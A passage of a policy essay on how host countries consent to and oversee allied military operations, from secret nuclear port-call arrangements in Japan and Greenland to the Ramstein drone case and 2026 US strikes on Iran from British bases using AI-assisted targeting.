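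The American navy tested the word hardest in 1972, when it wanted to make Yokosuka, near Tokyo, the home port of the aircraft carrier *Midway*. A ship based in a harbour is harder to describe as passing through. The State Department feared that the Japanese public would see the difference and force its government to ask for consultation, so it recommended removing the carrier's nuclear weapons. According to Kristensen, the head of the navy rejected this as "operationally unacceptable". Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, argued that basing a carrier in Japan was not a major change in deployment and so required no consultation. He also relied on Ohira's remarks in 1963, which no Japanese government had since challenged. The *Midway* stayed for nearly two decades. Its crew had special procedures for taking nuclear weapons off the ship outside Japanese territory, and Kristensen infers an unwritten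 bargain under which the weapons could enter port but not go ashore.

Japan could have asked for consultation at any time but mostly preferred not to. In the 1972 correspondence, Acting Secretary of State U. Alexis Johnson wrote that Washington had long wanted to avoid formal consultation and that the Japanese government, "anxious to avoid responsibility for our actions", had agreed. Some Danish ministers had the same worry in the 1950s. *Nuclear Noh Drama* (Tanaka and Wampler 2009) relays a Kyodo report that Japan claimed only three nautical miles of territorial sea in five strategic straits, although the law allowed twelve, so that nuclear-armed American ships could pass without entering Japanese waters, where the question of consultation could arise.

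### The Okinawa minute and the inquiry of 2010

The United States had governed Okinawa since the Second World War and kept nuclear weapons there. When President Nixon and Sato agreed in November 1969 to return it to Japan, Nixon accepted that the weapons would leave, but the two men also signed a secret minute allowing them back in an emergency. Kei Wakaizumi, a professor who acted as Sato's private envoy, later published the draft. The minute still provided for consultation, but Japan promised in advance to meet the American requirement "without delay". Tanaka's description of the deal as letting the United States bring weapons in "without prior notice" is therefore not quite right.

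Japanese governments denied all of this for decades. After the opposition won the 2009 election, the new foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, ordered an inquiry, and Sato's family was found to have a signed copy of the Okinawa minute. In March 2010 the Foreign Ministry published its own report, along with an expert committee's report and a large set of documents. *Japan Releases NCND Documents* (Lewis 2010) lists these for English readers. The committee concluded that the two governments had a "tacit agreement" on port calls. In its view, they had read the 1960 texts differently, had realized this, and had chosen not to resolve the difference. It was more cautious about the Okinawa minute because it found no sign that Sato had told his successors, and a secret promise may not bind a government that has never heard of it.

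The ministry maintained that Japan had never regarded the Record of Discussion as a secret pact, according to Japan Press Weekly, a Communist Party publication. The party, which had published the Record in 2000, answered that a government which admitted the Record existed had to admit the pact too. A document that the historian Akira Kurosaki found in the US National Archives supports the party's view. Zee News reports that it shows Kishi and Fujiyama knew, while negotiating the 1960 treaty, that the Record would let nuclear-armed ships enter port without consultation. If so, the "tacit agreement" was an ordinary agreement that Tokyo later found embarrassing. But the document is American, so it is better evidence of what American officials believed they had conveyed than of what Kishi thought he had accepted.

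### Neither confirm nor deny

Japan's arrangement lasted so long partly because the United States would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship or base held nuclear weapons. This policy, which dates from the late 1950s, kept Soviet planners uncertain about where the weapons were. It had to cover ships without nuclear weapons too, because if the navy had issued denials for those ships, its silence about the others would have revealed that they carried them.

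Under the policy, a host that asked what a ship carried received the same answer whatever was on board, so its consent meant very little. Japan's right to be consulted before an "introduction" then depended on American officials raising the matter, and they believed that a port call gave them no reason to. The Japanese government told the Diet that the ships could not be carrying nuclear weapons because Washington had not asked for consultation. Both governments could say that they honoured the treaty, and American officials never had to issue a false denial. When independent researchers obtained navy records in 1989 showing that the carrier *Ticonderoga* had brought nuclear weapons into Japan in 1965, Tokyo, by Kristensen's account, waited for the criticism to pass.

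Kristensen also found an activity that the 1960 definitions did not cover. From 1967 to 1972, an American office at Fuchu, just outside Tokyo, wrote the Pacific reconnaissance section of the American plan for nuclear war. The Record of Discussion did not require the Americans to consult anyone about the office's staff and papers, because they were not equipment. Few people noticed the office, although carriers drew crowds of protesters.

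In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered tactical nuclear weapons removed from American surface ships, and the dispute over port calls lost most of its practical importance. The two governments had not settled what "introduction" meant.

### Denmark's letter about Greenland

Denmark told its NATO allies in 1957 that it would not accept nuclear weapons on its soil under the circumstances of the time. Greenland was Danish, and the United States ran a large air base at Thule under a 1951 defence agreement. That autumn the American ambassador, Val Peterson, asked the Danish prime minister, H. C. Hansen, whether Denmark would wish to be told if the United States stored nuclear weapons in Greenland.

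Hansen replied on 16 November in a secret, unofficial note. He pointed out that Peterson had presented no concrete plan and had not asked for Denmark's attitude, and concluded that the remarks called for no comment from him. The United States took this as permission and kept nuclear bombs at Thule for part of 1958, and nuclear warheads for air defence missiles there from 1959 to 1965.

Peterson had offered only to inform Denmark, which is the least a host country can receive, and Hansen avoided even that. This let him say truthfully that Denmark had never agreed. His successors faced the consequences in January 1968, when an American B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed on the sea ice near Thule and scattered plutonium. The Danish government declared that its policy barred nuclear weapons from Greenland. Hansen's note became public only in 1995.

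In a 2004 amendment to the Greenland agreement, the United States promised to consult and inform Denmark, including Greenland's own government, before making any "significant changes" to its military operations or facilities there. The promise covers much more than weapons, but its wording has the same weakness as "major changes" had in Japan, because an ally can always claim that a change is not significant.

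### New Zealand's refusal

New Zealand insisted on knowing whether visiting American ships carried nuclear weapons. David Lange's Labour government won the 1984 election on a promise to keep out nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. The United States then asked to send the *Buchanan*, an old, conventionally powered destroyer that could carry nuclear depth charges but probably had none aboard. Washington would not confirm that there were none. In February 1985 New Zealand refused the visit because it could not establish what the ship was carrying.

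The United States cut back military exercises and intelligence sharing with New Zealand, and in 1986 suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, their treaty with Australia. American officials worried more about the example New Zealand had set than about losing access to its harbours, because Japan or Denmark might also have started asking whether visiting ships carried nuclear weapons.

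New Zealand's nuclear-free law of 1987 allows the prime minister to admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that the ship will carry no nuclear explosive device when it enters. The visitor need not declare anything. The prime minister decides from whatever information and advice is available, and the ship stays out if that is not enough. The law also makes no distinction between visiting and introducing, so New Zealand avoided Japan's argument over whether a visit counts as introduction. The American destroyer *Sampson* visited under this law in 2016, but the judgement was easy because American surface ships had carried no nuclear weapons for over twenty years.

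A host's right to consent to what is brought onto its territory fails if the allies have not agreed on what the key term means or if the host cannot see what arrives. Japan's arrangement had both faults. New Zealand fixed the vague wording by law but still could not see inside the ship, so it could only refuse entry. In each case the United States held the information, and no host found a way to get it that was compatible with the alliance.

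### What would count as bringing in military AI

Before two governments could apply rules about consent to military AI brought onto the territory, they would have to decide what the consent covers, because AI, unlike a warhead, is not always a physical object that someone carries across a border. Four cases show how hard this is.

An ally might fly in a surveillance and strike drone whose software could choose its own targets, with that function switched off. Under a rule about "introducing autonomous weapons", the ally can reasonably say that it has introduced a remotely piloted aircraft. The drone resembles the missiles that Japan accepted without warheads in 1955. If the ally later sends an update that switches the function on, the update is the equivalent of the warhead, but it arrives over a network and leaves no trace that the host could see from outside the base. The number and location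 of the drones stay the same, so a rule based on counting units or inspecting cargo would not cover the change.

In another case, nothing enters the host country. The ally runs a targeting model on a server at home and feeds it data from the host, such as intercepted calls or radar tracks. Germany has attached conditions to data it shares. IMI (2016), a German anti-militarisation group, reproduces part of a parliamentary hearing about information that German agencies had passed to the Americans with a disclaimer limiting it to intelligence purposes. One member suggested that the disclaimer was a sufficient safeguard. Konstantin von Notz, a Green member, asked whether CIA drone strikes counted as intelligence activity. If they did, the disclaimer permitted the use that many Germans assumed it ruled out, because "intelligence purposes" was as loose a term as "introduction" had been.

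The remaining case, a relay station that passes signals between a drone and its operators, has already gone through the courts.

### The Ramstein litigation

Crews in the United States fly armed drones over Yemen. Because of the earth's curvature, no single satellite can link the crews to the drones, so the signals pass through the American air base at Ramstein in western Germany. According to Alpmann Schmidt's *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025), a commentary for German law students, American forces informed the German defence ministry in April 2010 and November 2011 of plans for a relay station that would help control armed drones, and the ministry replied in December 2011 that it had no objection.

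On 29 August 2012 an American drone strike on the Yemeni village of Khashamir killed a cleric, a policeman and three suspected members of al-Qaida. Relatives from the bin Ali Jaber family sued the German government in 2014. They argued that Germany's constitution, which protects the right to life, obliged Germany to stop the use of Ramstein air base for such strikes. They did not ask the court to judge the United States.

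A court in Cologne dismissed the claim in 2015, but the appeal court in Münster partly reversed that ruling in 2019. According to a paper by the Bundestag's research service, the appeal court found weighty evidence that at least some of the strikes broke international law and strong grounds to think that the relay station was central to them. It ordered the government to satisfy itself that the Americans used Ramstein for strikes in Yemen only in accordance with international law. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that order in 2020, and the family turned to the Federal Constitutional Court.

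The court rejected their complaint on 15 July 2025, but held that Germany has a general mandate to uphold basic human rights and the core of humanitarian law even abroad. This mandate becomes a concrete duty that a victim can enforce if there is a "sufficient connection to German state power" and a "serious risk of a systematic violation" of the relevant international law, according to JURIST's *Germany top court dismisses case challenging US use of air base* (2025). The claimants need not be German or live in Germany.

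The family largely won on the link to Germany. The judges said that the circumstances appeared capable of giving Germany a special responsibility, since the Americans had built equipment on German soil that the strikes needed, and the government knew about it. A link can arise from what German authorities merely tolerate, even if the decision to strike was made elsewhere. This weakens an assurance on which Berlin had relied. *Top German Court Allows US Air Base Facility to Support Drone Attacks* (2025), a news agency report, notes Washington's position that it does not launch, control or command drone missions from Germany, which can be true even if every signal goes through Ramstein.

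The complaint failed because the court saw no serious risk of systematic violations. It found the American view of who is a lawful target defensible, though others dispute it. Ermert, in *Ramstein landmark ruling*, quotes the court's statement that even a high number of civilian casualties could not establish such a risk by itself. German courts must also give great weight to their own government's legal opinion on such matters if it is defensible. Because no duty had arisen, the court left open whether an American assurance would have fulfilled one. Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*, report that the court applied the same reasoning in February 2026 when it declined to hear a complaint about German arms exports to Israel, so the test seems settled.

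The judgment matters for AI because it ties responsibility to what a territory contributes, whether or not a weapon is present. Ramstein also houses the largest American centre for distributing and analysing military data outside the United States, according to *No responsibility, no consequences*, a statement by ECCHR, the legal group that supported the family. If analysts or software there selected targets for unlawful strikes, the link to Germany would be at least as strong as it was for the relay. A commercial server through which some of the traffic happened to pass would probably not create a strong enough link, since the court stressed that the relay was purpose-built.

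Germany's knowledge of the relay helped to establish the link, so the ruling also gives a government that fears litigation a reason to prefer, as Hansen did, not to be told.

### A trigger based on function

In all four cases a host would do better to ask what a system can now do than what has crossed the border. A consultation clause on that basis might read:

> The deploying state will consult the host before any system that operates from the host's territory, or depends on data or signals from it, becomes able to (a) select and attack targets without further human action, (b) propose targets for people to approve, or (c) carry the data or commands that another system needs to do either. It will consult again before it adds kinds of target, expands the area or reduces human checking. This applies whether the change comes through hardware, software, a setting or a connection.

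"Becomes able" needs a definition, or allies will interpret it differently, as they did "introduction". It could mean that the software is installed and the deploying state can enable it without delivering anything more.

If consultation is required whenever the autonomous function is on board, it applies to a drone that arrives with autonomy switched off. This strict rule would also cover every new Patriot battery because of its automatic mode, and a host under threat of missile attack will not want a diplomatic exchange about each one. The two governments could consult once for each type of system and record the answer. If the software is not on board, the drone may enter without consultation, and the next event that matters is a software update that could add the function.

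The clause plainly covers an update that installs or switches on autonomy. But the host will not see the update happen, and must rely on the deploying state to report it until the two agree on which records the host may inspect. Such an agreement raises problems of secrecy. Some changes will also be hard to classify. Engineers may retrain a model so that it labels many more vehicles as missile launchers, without changing any setting. The deploying state will be tempted to reason as Laird did about the *Midway* and decide that the change is too small to mention. New Zealand's law suggests a way to make the deploying state responsible for explaining such changes. The host would permit a system to operate only while its own minister was satisfied about what the system could do, so an unexplained update would put that permission in doubt. However, the United States suspended its security guarantee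 to New Zealand over its nuclear policy, and a host that needs its ally's protection may not be willing to risk the same response.

The word "depends" in the draft doesn't work for a targeting model on a foreign server, because Maven merges so many sources that no one could easily prove that a particular target depended on one of them. "Receives" is a better word, because a host can list the feeds it supplies and can stop them. The clause would then apply when the host agrees to a new feed, and it should state which functions the feed may serve, including whether a model may use it to propose people as targets. After that the host has little control, since it cannot tell where its data went. It has even less control over data that American sensors collect on its soil and send home directly.

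The relay station falls under (c). The draft would have changed less in this case than one might expect, because the Americans did tell Germany what the station was for, and Germany did not object. But Germany's consent covered a building, and nothing required the United States to ask again, even as the strikes in Yemen drew criticism. Under the draft, the United States would have to ask again before the station served weapons with a new function or strikes in a new area. Permission for particular missions would still be a separate matter.

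The relay at Ramstein gives Germany some influence only because a remotely piloted drone needs a constant link to its crew. A drone that selected its own targets could operate with a much more limited link, and perhaps with none once it had been programmed with its mission. As drones became more autonomous, their owner would need Ramstein less, and Germany would lose its influence when it had the most reason to use it.

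## Consent to missions launched from the territory

Host countries can see a bomber leave a runway much more easily than a signal pass through a relay station, and they have long wanted a say in where the bomber goes. In April 1986, American F-111 bombers flew from England to attack Libya after President Reagan asked for Margaret Thatcher's agreement. She told the Commons that she had agreed to strikes on specific Libyan targets tied to terrorism but had reserved her position on anything more general. France and Spain would not let the bombers cross their airspace, so the crews flew around both countries and entered the Mediterranean at Gibraltar. Italy also refused, according to AP's *Spain closes airspace to U.S. planes involved in Iran war* (2026).

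France and Spain could check by radar whether the Americans had respected their decision. Thatcher had to rely on the Americans, because her consent depended on what the crews aimed at in Libya. In 2026 Britain gave the same kind of consent in a much larger war, in which the United States used AI to help choose its targets.

### Britain refuses, then agrees

Before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, Britain had reportedly refused an American request to fly from its bases. Drone Wars UK's *The use of Fairford air base for US military strikes against Iran* (2026), a briefing by a group that campaigns against the strikes, traces the story to a report in The Times on 19 February. The next day, an MP asked the Ministry of Defence whether the Americans had requested the use of RAF Fairford, an airfield in Gloucestershire, for air strikes on Iran. The defence minister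 Al Carns replied after 32 days and mentioned only a later request, which the prime minister had already announced (Carns (2026), in *Iran*).

Britain's initial refusal is fairly well attested. According to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026), Prime Minister Keir Starmer at first rejected the request because he needed to be satisfied that any military action was legal. The defence secretary told MPs that Britain had agreed to a "new US request", which implies an earlier one (Healey, in *Middle East Update Oral Statement*). Starmer told Parliament that Britain had deliberately stayed out of the first strikes and that President Trump disagreed with the decision (Starmer (2026), in *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran*). The war began anyway from other bases, which the arrangements of the 1950s had always left the Americans free to use.

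Iran answered with missiles and drones against countries across the region, including several that had taken no part. Its strikes hit airports and hotels where British citizens were staying, and narrowly missed British personnel at a base in Bahrain. On 1 March Starmer announced that the United States had asked to use British bases for a "specific and limited defensive purpose" and that he had agreed. He said in *PM statement on Iran* (Starmer, 2026) that the only way to stop the missiles was to destroy them in their depots or launchers. Britain itself would not join the strikes.

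The 1952 communiqué makes American use of the bases in an emergency a matter for joint decision. On this occasion the Americans asked, and Britain first refused, then agreed on conditions. No bomber is known to have attacked from Britain between the refusal and the agreement. This is about as good a result as a host could expect when it withholds consent to a conventional campaign.

The conditions were less satisfactory, because ministers described them in several ways on the same day. Starmer's broadcast covered missiles in depots and launchers. The UK Government's (2026) legal summary covered "missile facilities in Iran which were involved in launching strikes at regional allies". Starmer also spoke of "the launchers and the infrastructure that sits behind them". Human Rights Watch (2026) quoted those words in a letter to the attorney general about possible British involvement in unlawful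 strikes. The broadcast would cover a depot that had not yet supplied any launch, but the legal summary arguably would not. A command post or a bridge might count as infrastructure behind a launcher.

The legal summary is the narrowest of the three because Britain justified its help as collective self-defence, which means using force to help a state that has been attacked and has asked for assistance. Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran* identifies the distinction between offensive and defensive action as the core of the government's position. The Gulf states had asked for help, and Britain regarded them as victims who had stayed out of the war. It could not say the same of the United States or Israel, which had started the bombing. The permission therefore had to distinguish missile sites that threatened the Gulf states from all others.

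Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubts that anyone could apply the British terms in practice. The same launcher may fire at Kuwait one night and at Israel or an American ship the next. Read literally, the terms would bar a crew from Fairford from attacking a launcher that threatened only American forces, and it's hard to imagine an American commander enforcing that. Chatham House also points out that the test depends on where a site has fired, while the military reason for destroying it is where it will fire next.

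### From regional allies to shipping

Iran had meanwhile begun attacking ships in the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil leaves. Ministers met on 20 March and afterwards confirmed that the agreement includes American operations against "missile sites and capabilities being used to attack ships" there (UK Government, *Statement on the conflict in the Middle East*, 2026).

Ministers used the word "confirmed", which avoided announcing a new permission, but nothing published on 1 March had mentioned shipping. "Capabilities" is also a broader word than "facilities", since it could include a radar, a boat or a drone workshop. Drone Wars UK complained that the government had published no legal case for the change. Iran had struck vessels flying the Red Ensign, the flag of British merchant ships, so the government could have argued that Britain was defending its own ships as well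 as its friends', but it did not publish that argument in any detail.

Japan's right to prior consultation shrank because the deploying state interpreted "introduction" narrowly. In this case the host itself widened the limit, three weeks after setting it and under pressure from a president who complained that the host was doing too little. If the host's ministers can widen a limit by "confirming" it, the limit does not bind them very tightly, whatever its effect on the ally.

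### Bombers at Fairford

American forces began using the British bases at the end of the first week of March, and a B-1 bomber landed at Fairford on 7 March (AFP, in Al-Monitor, 2026). Drone Wars UK counted 18 B-1s and B-52s arriving between 6 and 13 March and dated the first bombing mission to 10 March. The permission also covered Diego Garcia, a joint base in the Indian Ocean. Carns named Fairford and Diego Garcia when an MP asked about RAF Akrotiri in Cyprus (Carns, 2026, in *USA*).

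Christoph Bergs, an airpower researcher, expected the defensive limit to keep the number of sorties modest unless the policy changed (RUSI's *UK confirms US military now using British bases for operations against Iran* (2026)). Nobody outside the two governments can say whether he was right. According to Drone Wars UK, most of the bombers flew without appearing on public flight trackers, and the base put up screens that hid which bombs the crews loaded.

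House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) records that a conditional ceasefire took effect on 8 April. In June the MP Caroline Voaden told the Commons that a constituent's sister, who lived beside Fairford, had reported bombers flying around the clock in May. Voaden sought the foreign secretary's assurance that the base had been used only for defensive strikes (Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 9th June 2026* (2026)). The sister's report, relayed by her brother, is weak evidence of anything beyond the noise, since the flights could have been training, or patrols in case the ceasefire collapsed. But it does show how little people living beside the runway can learn. She could count take-offs but could not tell from them what the crews went on to do.

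The Americans resumed their strikes in July, as Britain was changing prime minister. On Friday 17 July Starmer chaired a meeting at which ministers kept the existing policy for both bases. Andy Burnham took office the following Monday, was told of the decision and agreed with it, according to anonymous sources (Al Arabiya English's *New UK PM Burnham approves use of UK bases* (2026)). Trump was by then threatening to attack bridges and power plants, and British officials worried, with reason, about the legal consequences. In one night of the renewed strikes, US Central Command reported hitting command centres, launch sites and air defences. Launch sites fell within the British terms, but command centres and air defences probably did not, and the published account did not specify which aircraft hit which targets.

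That same month Iran's Revolutionary Guards named Fairford as a base the Americans had used and declared any such base a legitimate target (The Jerusalem Post, *Armed forces ready to defend country after Iran threatens bases, UK says*). In late September British police arrested five men near the base on suspicion of preparing terrorist acts, and later arrested a sixth. Burnham thought Iran was probably behind the suspected plot, but Iran denied it. Police released all six on bail, and the incident remained largely unexplained, according to Herbst-Bayliss and Young (2026, *US removes bombers from UK base at centre of suspected Iranian plot*). An American official described a plan to attack with "multiple drones", and the Pentagon flew 12 B-1s home (Turse, 2026, *The U.S. Military Struggles to Protect Its Bases Amid Failing Iran War*).

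Limiting missions from British bases to defensive strikes did not protect Britain from Iran. Chatham House had predicted in March that Iran would be unable to tell which strikes from those bases were supposed to be defensive. Refusing outright did not guarantee safety either. Gulf states that hosted American bases insisted they had allowed no attacks on Iran from their soil, but Iran bombed them anyway. It also hit the British base at Akrotiri, which Britain's permission did not cover. A host that limits its ally's missions strengthens its legal position and perhaps faces less opposition in its own parliament, but the enemy may ignore the limit.

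### Spain, Italy and France

Spain denied the United States the use of Rota and Morón, two jointly operated bases in the south of the country. On 30 March its defence minister, Margarita Robles, announced that Spanish airspace was closed to American aircraft involved in the war. She called the war "profoundly illegal" and said the Americans had known Spain's position from the beginning (AP). The next day she said the bases could be used only for the collective defence of NATO allies (L'Orient Today, *Europe pushes back on US military operations*, 2026). Trump threatened to cut off trade with Spain.

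Italy refused to let "some US bombers" land at Sigonella, a base in Sicily, on their way to the Middle East. According to the newspaper Corriere della Sera, whose account L'Orient Today relays, Italy refused because the Americans had not requested clearance and nobody had consulted the Italian military leadership, as the treaties on the bases required. Unnamed sources confirmed the refusal to Reuters, but the reason comes only from the newspaper. If the newspaper is right, Italy could enforce what was only a duty to consult, because the bombers needed clearance to land and an Italian could refuse it.

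France refused to let Israeli planes carry American weapons for the war through its airspace. In 2003, the French government opposed the invasion of Iraq but still let American and British jets fly over France. The foreign minister at the time defended allowing the flights to the French parliament as one of the practices that allies must respect.

Compliance with the Spanish and Italian refusals was easier to monitor than compliance with Britain's conditional consent. Spanish controllers can see an American aircraft entering their airspace, although they may have to ask where it is going. Italy only had to know whether anyone had asked for permission. Britain's consent depended on the history of a building in Iran, and the evidence was in American databases.

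The countries that refused gave up any influence over the missions that then left from elsewhere, while Britain's partial consent might have steered some strikes towards launchers. Drone Wars UK argues instead that bombing launchers from Fairford freed other aircraft and bases for the offensive part of the war. This seems right, because the Americans wanted to destroy the launchers in any case. The British terms limited which targets the Fairford bombers could strike but removed none from the American list. But Britain has a better argument, which is that missiles were falling on the Gulf states and bombers flying a shorter route could find and hit launchers more often. The route was shorter, but only the sortie records could show how much difference that made.

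### How the United States chose its targets

According to widely reported figures, the Americans struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. By 8 April, the White House counted more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the total included over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Those three groups make up 38 percent of the total, and on a strict reading of the legal summary, bombers from Fairford could attack almost none of the targets in them.

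Senior American officials told reporters that the Pentagon had relied on the Maven Smart System to identify its most important targets and to help choose the weapons. Since late 2024 the system had included Claude, a language model from Anthropic. With the two combined, commanders could generate lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, rank them by importance, and get a new list within minutes of receiving damage reports.

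American officials have not published how many of the 13,000 targets came from Maven, how many an analyst had found first, how long people spent checking each one, or how often they rejected a proposal. Klare writes that human officers "supposedly" review every target before anyone issues a strike order. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House worried that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without checking it, could make this approval a formality. The worry is reasonable, and studies of automation in other fields support it, but it is not a finding about this war.

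It is hard to apportion blame for the worst known error of the campaign. On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. According to Klare's account of Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list that people had not supervised adequately. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed human error. Both accounts could be true, because an out-of-date map would mislead an analyst and a program alike, and fewer people would have time to notice the mistake in a program's list of a thousand targets.

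The Minab strike involved no British base, because it was a cruise missile strike and came a day before Britain gave permission. It is still a relevant example for a host country, because a British officer who checked only the same database entry would have seen a military site.

According to Klare, the Pentagon later barred Anthropic because the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it. Even if Britain had thoroughly examined the American targeting software in March, it would have had to examine it again when the model inside changed, and the published terms did not require the Americans to mention the change.

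### What ministers would not answer

Britain's permission depended on the kind of target an aircraft hit, so MPs and journalists kept asking who checked the targets. Their questions became steadily more precise, but they did not get more precise answers.

On 5 March an MP asked whether the agreement limited the types of operation. Carns replied on 10 March with the "specific and limited" formula and added that permissions were considered "on a case-by-case basis". The Labour MP Richard Burgon asked whether the government could approve or refuse individual targets, and whether it would publish a list of American strikes from British territory. Carns answered both questions by declining to comment on "foreign nations' military operations", as Langford reported for the UK Defence Journal. On 13 April Carns gave the same reply when asked whether Britain had any role in selecting and verifying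 targets. On 27 April he gave it twice more, when asked how Britain monitored American use of the bases (Carns) and how many times aircraft from Britain had struck Iran (Carns). On 21 May an MP asked what safeguards ensured that the strikes complied with humanitarian law, and on 3 June the ministry replied that permission depended on the "nature and purpose" of the activity (UK Parliament's *Iran* (2026)).

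Governments routinely refuse to discuss an ally's operations, and a government that refuses to comment may still be checking carefully in private. Publishing a list of strikes from Fairford could have helped Iran work out the bombers' routes. But on 19 May an MP asked about Britain's own conduct, specifically whether the defence secretary reviewed "target-level information" before approving American missions. A yes or no would have revealed nothing about American plans. Carns restated the permission and again cited operational security.

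"Case-by-case" could mean that someone in London reviews each mission before take-off, presumably knowing its purpose. It could also mean that Britain made one decision covering the whole defensive campaign on 1 March, amended it on 20 March and renewed it in July, and that the bombers flew under it. The July meeting considered the policy as a whole, which fits the second reading better but does not rule out checks on each mission. Ministers avoided almost the same question in the 1980s, when Lord Kennet asked it about cruise missiles.

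Even if Britain had checked every mission, its checks might not have covered the targets. An American operations centre assigns the missions, and Drone Wars UK thinks it possible that some crews took off from Fairford without a target. It cites the Iraq war of 2003, when bombers from the base joined a pool of aircraft over Iraq and controllers called them in as targets appeared. The group also thinks it unlikely that Britain had independent intelligence to check American claims about a particular site. Drone Wars UK is a campaign group, and Britain's close intelligence relationship with the United States somewhat weakens this claim. But much of the intelligence available to Britain would have come from the Americans, and some of it from the same databases that fed Maven.

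### Red cards and national caveats

The red card is an established way for a government in a coalition to keep its forces out of a strike. The government's officer in the coalition headquarters checks the targets that planners have assigned to the nation's aircraft against its laws and rules of engagement, and can refuse any that fail. Governments can also set limits in advance through national caveats, which tell the coalition at the outset what their forces will not do, where they will not go, or which weapons they will not use.

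In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO governments reviewed sensitive targets, and each could keep its own pilots away from a target it objected to. The United States assigned targets to its stealth aircraft and cruise missiles through a separate American-only process, so allied objections did not necessarily affect those strikes. In Afghanistan, Germany kept most of its troops in the north. When it sent reconnaissance jets in 2007, it also limited NATO's sharing of their images with the separate American-led counter-terrorism operation, one of the few national restrictions that covered data. In Libya in 2011, the Netherlands sent fighters to help enforce the no-fly zone but did not let them bomb ground targets. Only eight NATO members flew strike missions.

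Red cards work because the government that uses one owns the aircraft. Nobody can make a Dutch pilot drop a bomb if the Dutch government refuses. The planners then give the target to somebody else, so the card mostly changes who carries out a strike. That is often enough for a small ally worried about its own legal responsibility.

The red card, which lets a country's officers veto the use of its own aircraft, did not help Britain at Fairford because the bombers belonged to the United States and took off under a purely American chain of command. Drone Wars UK accepts that British officers may have been working in American operations centres, where they could have held a red card over British aircraft, but considers it unlikely that they could have stopped an American aircraft on an American mission.

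Press accounts after the Kosovo war reported that Britain had wanted a stronger power, a veto over the targets of American B-52s flying from Fairford, their British base in that war. This kind of red card would come from hosting the aircraft rather than owning them. A British officer in the American operations centre would see every target assigned to a Fairford bomber and could withdraw the bomber from any of them. The Americans could still hit the target with an aircraft from somewhere else, so the arrangement would constrain them much less than a veto over the strike. It would be inconvenient, and it might be too slow for a launcher about to fire. But a host that has agreed only to certain missions would be asking only for a way to apply that agreement.

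### How many people it would take

Based on calculations for one base, a host could probably read target files as fast as AI software produces them. This sort of review therefore still seems possible, at least there, although many people assume that AI has ruled it out.

If a reviewer needs 30 minutes per target to look at the imagery, the evidence for what the site is, and the estimate of civilian harm, then reviewing the 1,000 targets reported for the first day would take 500 hours. That would require 63 people working eight-hour shifts, with about 21 on duty at any moment. At the average rate of about 340 targets a day, it would require 22 people.

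The half hour is an illustrative assumption. A simple case might take ten minutes, and a building in a crowded district could occupy a lawyer and an imagery analyst for most of a day. Covering days off and illness would raise staffing by perhaps half. But 1,000 targets is an upper bound for any one base, since it covers the whole American campaign on its busiest reported day, when Britain had not yet allowed any strikes from its territory. Fairford had 18 bombers, and a B-1 can carry 24 bombs of 2,000 pounds each. If all 18 had flown every day with that load, which no bomber force can sustain, and dropped each bomb on a different target, they would have hit 432 targets a day. Reviewing those would take 216 hours, or 27 people. The real number was probably a fraction of that, particularly if Bergs was right about modest sortie rates.

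The number of targets was probably not the obstacle for Britain, since a ministry that employs tens of thousands of people can find 27 reviewers. Access was the harder problem, because reviewers could do nothing without the target files. Timing was also a problem. The flight from Gloucestershire to Iran takes several hours, which is long enough to check a fixed target such as a depot if planners chose it before take-off. But if a crew learns of a mobile launcher while over Iran, no one in London has time to review the strike. The 18th Airborne Corps hoped to decide on a target every few seconds, and no host country could staff a review at that pace if every unit in a campaign were firing from its soil. Britain did not face that situation in 2026, but South Korea might face something like it in a war on its own territory.

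### Approving categories and auditing samples

A government that cannot or does not want to review each target can reasonably approve categories of target in advance and check a sample of strikes afterwards. Sampling is also accepted practice when auditors check a company's invoices.

The sampling part of the reply is sound in theory. If one strike in twenty broke the British terms, an inspector who checked 59 strikes at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one violation, however many strikes there had been. If one in a hundred broke the terms, the inspector would need to check 299. At half a working day per file, six people could check 59 files in a week. Britain could have done that before the July renewal and made the result a condition of continuing.

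An audit of this kind can detect a pattern, such as American planners gradually treating air defences as part of the missile threat, but it is likely to miss a single disaster. If one strike in 13,000 hit a school, a sample of 299 would include it about 2 percent of the time. A host would therefore also need to examine every strike with a credible report of civilian deaths. Because an audit takes place after the strikes, it cannot protect the people they hit, so it suits a host worried about gradual changes in its ally's conduct better than one worried about a particular strike.

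Approving categories of target is the weaker part of the arrangement, because the software sorts targets by what a camera or radar can show. A computer-vision model may recognise a missile launcher, but it cannot tell whether that launcher has fired at Kuwait, and Britain approved only launchers that have. Someone has to match the launcher to a past attack using launch detections and intercepted messages, and the match will often be a guess. If the Americans skipped that step and treated every launcher as eligible, they would be using a category Britain had never approved, and the target lists would look the same.

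A host should choose target categories that the ally's systems can apply, even if its lawyers would prefer finer ones. "Ballistic missile launchers and the depots that supply them, outside built-up areas" would have been much easier to check than the wording in Britain's legal summary. But it would have been wider in one respect, because it ignores whom the launcher had threatened, and Britain's legal case depended on that. Ministers who want both a defensible legal position and a rule they can verify may have to accept fewer missions from their bases, for instance by allowing attacks only on sites for which the Americans hand over evidence of a past launch.

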